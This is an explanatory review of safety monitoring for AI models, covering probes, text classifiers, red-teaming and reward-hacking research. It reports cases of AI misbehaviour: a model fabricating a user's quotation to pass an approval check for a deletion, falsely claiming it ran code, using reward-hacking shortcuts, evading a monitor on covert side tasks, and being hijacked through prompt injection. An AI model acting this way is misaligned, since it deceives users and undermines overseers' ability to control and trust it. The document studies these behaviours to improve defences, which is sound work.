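The researchers compared the probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it probably responds partly to scientific subject matter. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than averaging two text classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes from the text classifiers.

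Red-teamers also attacked the new system and three earlier designs. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
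| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the last row is based on a single vulnerability. At the first system's rate, red-teamers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in the same number of queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The paper also compares the new refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, but the paper's own version of that design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

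The same threshold can produce different refusal rates on different text. The researchers set the threshold of the whole-exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it refused 0.038% of real traffic. The change in text could instead have raised the refusal rate.

### Monitoring in recent Claude models

Anthropic uses a similar design against cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5.1, according to the model's September 2026 system card. A probe flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a language model then helps decide whether to block it. A probe is more likely to detect what its label says if it only has to detect a topic. The language model reads the text and handles the harder task of distinguishing attackers from defenders. Google has also deployed misuse probes in Gemini, based on the work of Kramár and colleagues.

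To check how often its safeguards block defensive work, Anthropic sampled requests that asked a model to find software vulnerabilities, drawing them from traffic its probes had flagged. This sample can reveal false alarms, but it excludes any requests the probes missed.

False alarms can also create new risks. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 hands flagged requests to an older model. Professional red-teamers made 1,100 attempts to hijack the agent through a web browser, and about 16% of them triggered a handover. About 12% of the attempts with a handover succeeded, compared with 0.9% of the rest, and they made up 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Part of the difference may arise because text that triggers a safeguard is also better at hijacking an agent. No attack succeeded once Anthropic switched on its probes for prompt injection and a classifier that approves actions, but the results don't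 separate the effects of the two.

Anthropic relies mainly on text to monitor its internal agents. Claude Opus 4.8 reads records of their sessions afterwards. It found Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this monitoring and other safeguards, including sandboxes, code reviews and classifiers that block actions.

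For Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, Anthropic used explanations of activations after behavioural monitoring had flagged transcripts. A Claude-based investigator with an NLA examined the flagged transcripts, and staff then reviewed clusters of its findings. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, features had provided the initial flags on training transcripts.

In one coding chat, the model wrote that its new strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA's descriptions included "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader could have told from the transcript that the claim was false. The descriptions add some evidence that the model internally represented the claim as false, but NLA descriptions also contain invented details. Because the investigator looked mainly at flagged transcripts, the findings don't show how often similar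 descriptions appear in honest sessions.

In November 2026, Anthropic released the next version of the model, again in two forms. Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. On evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score in that range is supposed to mean that awareness of being tested shaped one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Steering the model away from this awareness and rerunning the sessions would be a more direct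 test than having a judge score the transcripts.

### Activations in context

The misuse probes classify the content of a conversation. Predicting an agent's next action is harder, because a model that tends to cheat may have no opportunity to do so.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) studied Qwen, Llama and Falcon models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, on harmless examples or on mixtures of the two. The models acted as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, where the researchers had added shortcuts such as choosing an easy grader. A classifier built on SAE features gave each step a reward-hacking score between 0 and 1.

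The researchers tried to predict the next action from this score, with and without two other kinds of information. One was entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. The other was context, such as the step number, the previous action and whether a shortcut was available. They predicted both bad actions in general and exploits, meaning use of the shortcuts. These are the results for Qwen:

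| Information used | Bad actions: gain | Bad actions: caught | Exploits: gain | Exploits: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.020 | 19.7% | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Entropy only | 0.102 | 25.7% | – | – |
| Activations and entropy | – | – | 0.131 | 61.4% |
| All internal signals and context | 0.164 | 30.6% | 0.111 | 60.3% |

The gain is a monitor's improvement over a random ranking, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is larger when the monitor ranks risky steps first. The "caught" columns give the share of risky steps found by flagging the 20% of steps that the monitor ranks riskiest. Flagging 20% of steps at random would catch 20% of the risky ones on average.

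For bad actions, activations alone were therefore no better than chance by the second measure. But "bad" includes invalid actions and steps backwards, and there is little reason to expect a reward-hacking score to predict those. For exploits, activations alone caught the most cases, and context added almost nothing. The argument that activations need context rests mainly on the results for bad actions. Even the best result for exploits would be hard to use as an alarm, since catching 125 of the 184 exploits would mean about 1,340 false alarms in 7,322 steps.

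The results for Llama and Falcon are similar but weaker. Each of the three families had five versions of the model, fine-tuned on different data. For four of the five versions in each family, the best predictor of bad actions used something other than activations alone. Some of these comparisons between predictors involve only about 30 bad actions.

A high score also didn't mean that a model would cheat. The Qwen model trained only on reward hacking had an average score of 0.97 but used shortcuts in about 1% of its steps. A model trained on an equal mixture averaged 0.89 but used them in 22.5%. (The paper lists 45%, but its total of 184 fits the lower figure, so the 45% appears to count each exploit twice.) Llama trained only on reward hacking averaged 0.75 and never used a shortcut.

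The scores are hard to compare across model families too. After only harmless fine-tuning, Qwen averaged 0.50 and Llama 0.005, so a threshold chosen for one could be useless for the other.

### Checks an operator can run

Operators can check for many of these failures before they rely on an alarm. Researchers have tried most of these checks in other settings, but rarely on explanations applied to agent transcripts.

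| Check | Where researchers have tried it | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Score each kind of text separately | Features with explanations in Serbian; probes on nine kinds of Gemini prompt | Explanations on code and agent transcripts |
| Change the form but keep the meaning | Serbian alphabets, typos, rewritten Python programs | Tool calls and logs in different formats |
| Use examples from deployment | Anthropic's sample of security requests | Explanations written from an agent's own transcripts |
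| Recalibrate thresholds | Harmfulness classifiers in low-resource languages | Regular recalibration as an agent's tools change |
| Confirm the effect by steering | Translation features, Claude's unsafe-code feature, Qwen's reward-hacking direction | Routine steering tests for every feature that can raise an alarm |

The first two checks work well together. An operator could take a recorded session in which an agent deletes a database and rewrite the tool call as JSON, as a shell command and as a Python function. If the feature activates on only one version, its explanation needs to mention the format. A harmless session with the same format and vocabulary would test for false alarms.

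A random sample of traffic is enough to recalibrate a threshold, but not to measure how much harmful activity the monitor detects. In the invented service, a sample of 10,000 sessions would measure a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points, but it would contain only one harmful session on average. The harmful examples have to come from red-teaming or past incidents, and these may not resemble future attacks. For its weapons safeguards, Anthropic sets thresholds on ordinary conversations and uses red-teamers to test detection.

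A single steering result can mislead. Turning Claude's unsafe-code feature up and turning it down both suppressed the search for credentials, so testing only one direction would have given the wrong idea of the feature's role. Wilhelm and Kao reduced cheating in some of the models trained on mixtures by subtracting the reward-hacking direction from Qwen's activations. But they report only selected settings, and steering only when a score was high worked less consistently.

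### Reading the transcript instead

Having a language model read the transcript is simpler and often works at least as well. In Cooney and colleagues' tests of models trained to lie, a model that read the reasoning and the reply beat both deception probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many adaptive attacks as the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected. The falsification probe from *AgentDecept* caught only 19% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, even on agent sessions close to its training data. A text monitor can also quote the passage it flagged, which a reviewer can check much more easily than an explanation of a feature.

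Probes seem to do best when developers have many labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch. Alfano and colleagues had many such examples when their probe beat a language model at detecting cyber misuse. Probes also take so much less compute than a language model that an operator can run one on every token.

Monitors that read an agent's text can also miss misbehaviour, because a capable agent can choose what it writes. In the LinuxArena test, Mythos 5.1 tried to complete covert side tasks while Claude Opus 4.8 monitored it. With prompts optimised for stealth, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Anthropic also found that the model controls the contents of its reasoning better than most earlier models do, and considers this weak evidence that the reasoning may become harder to monitor.

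A probe that caught 40% of the cases the text monitor missed would reduce the share that escaped detection from 22% to about 13%, though it would add false alarms of its own. The benefit depends on whether the two monitors miss different cases. They did on weapons questions, where adding a probe helped more than adding a second text classifier. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for misbehaviour by agents.
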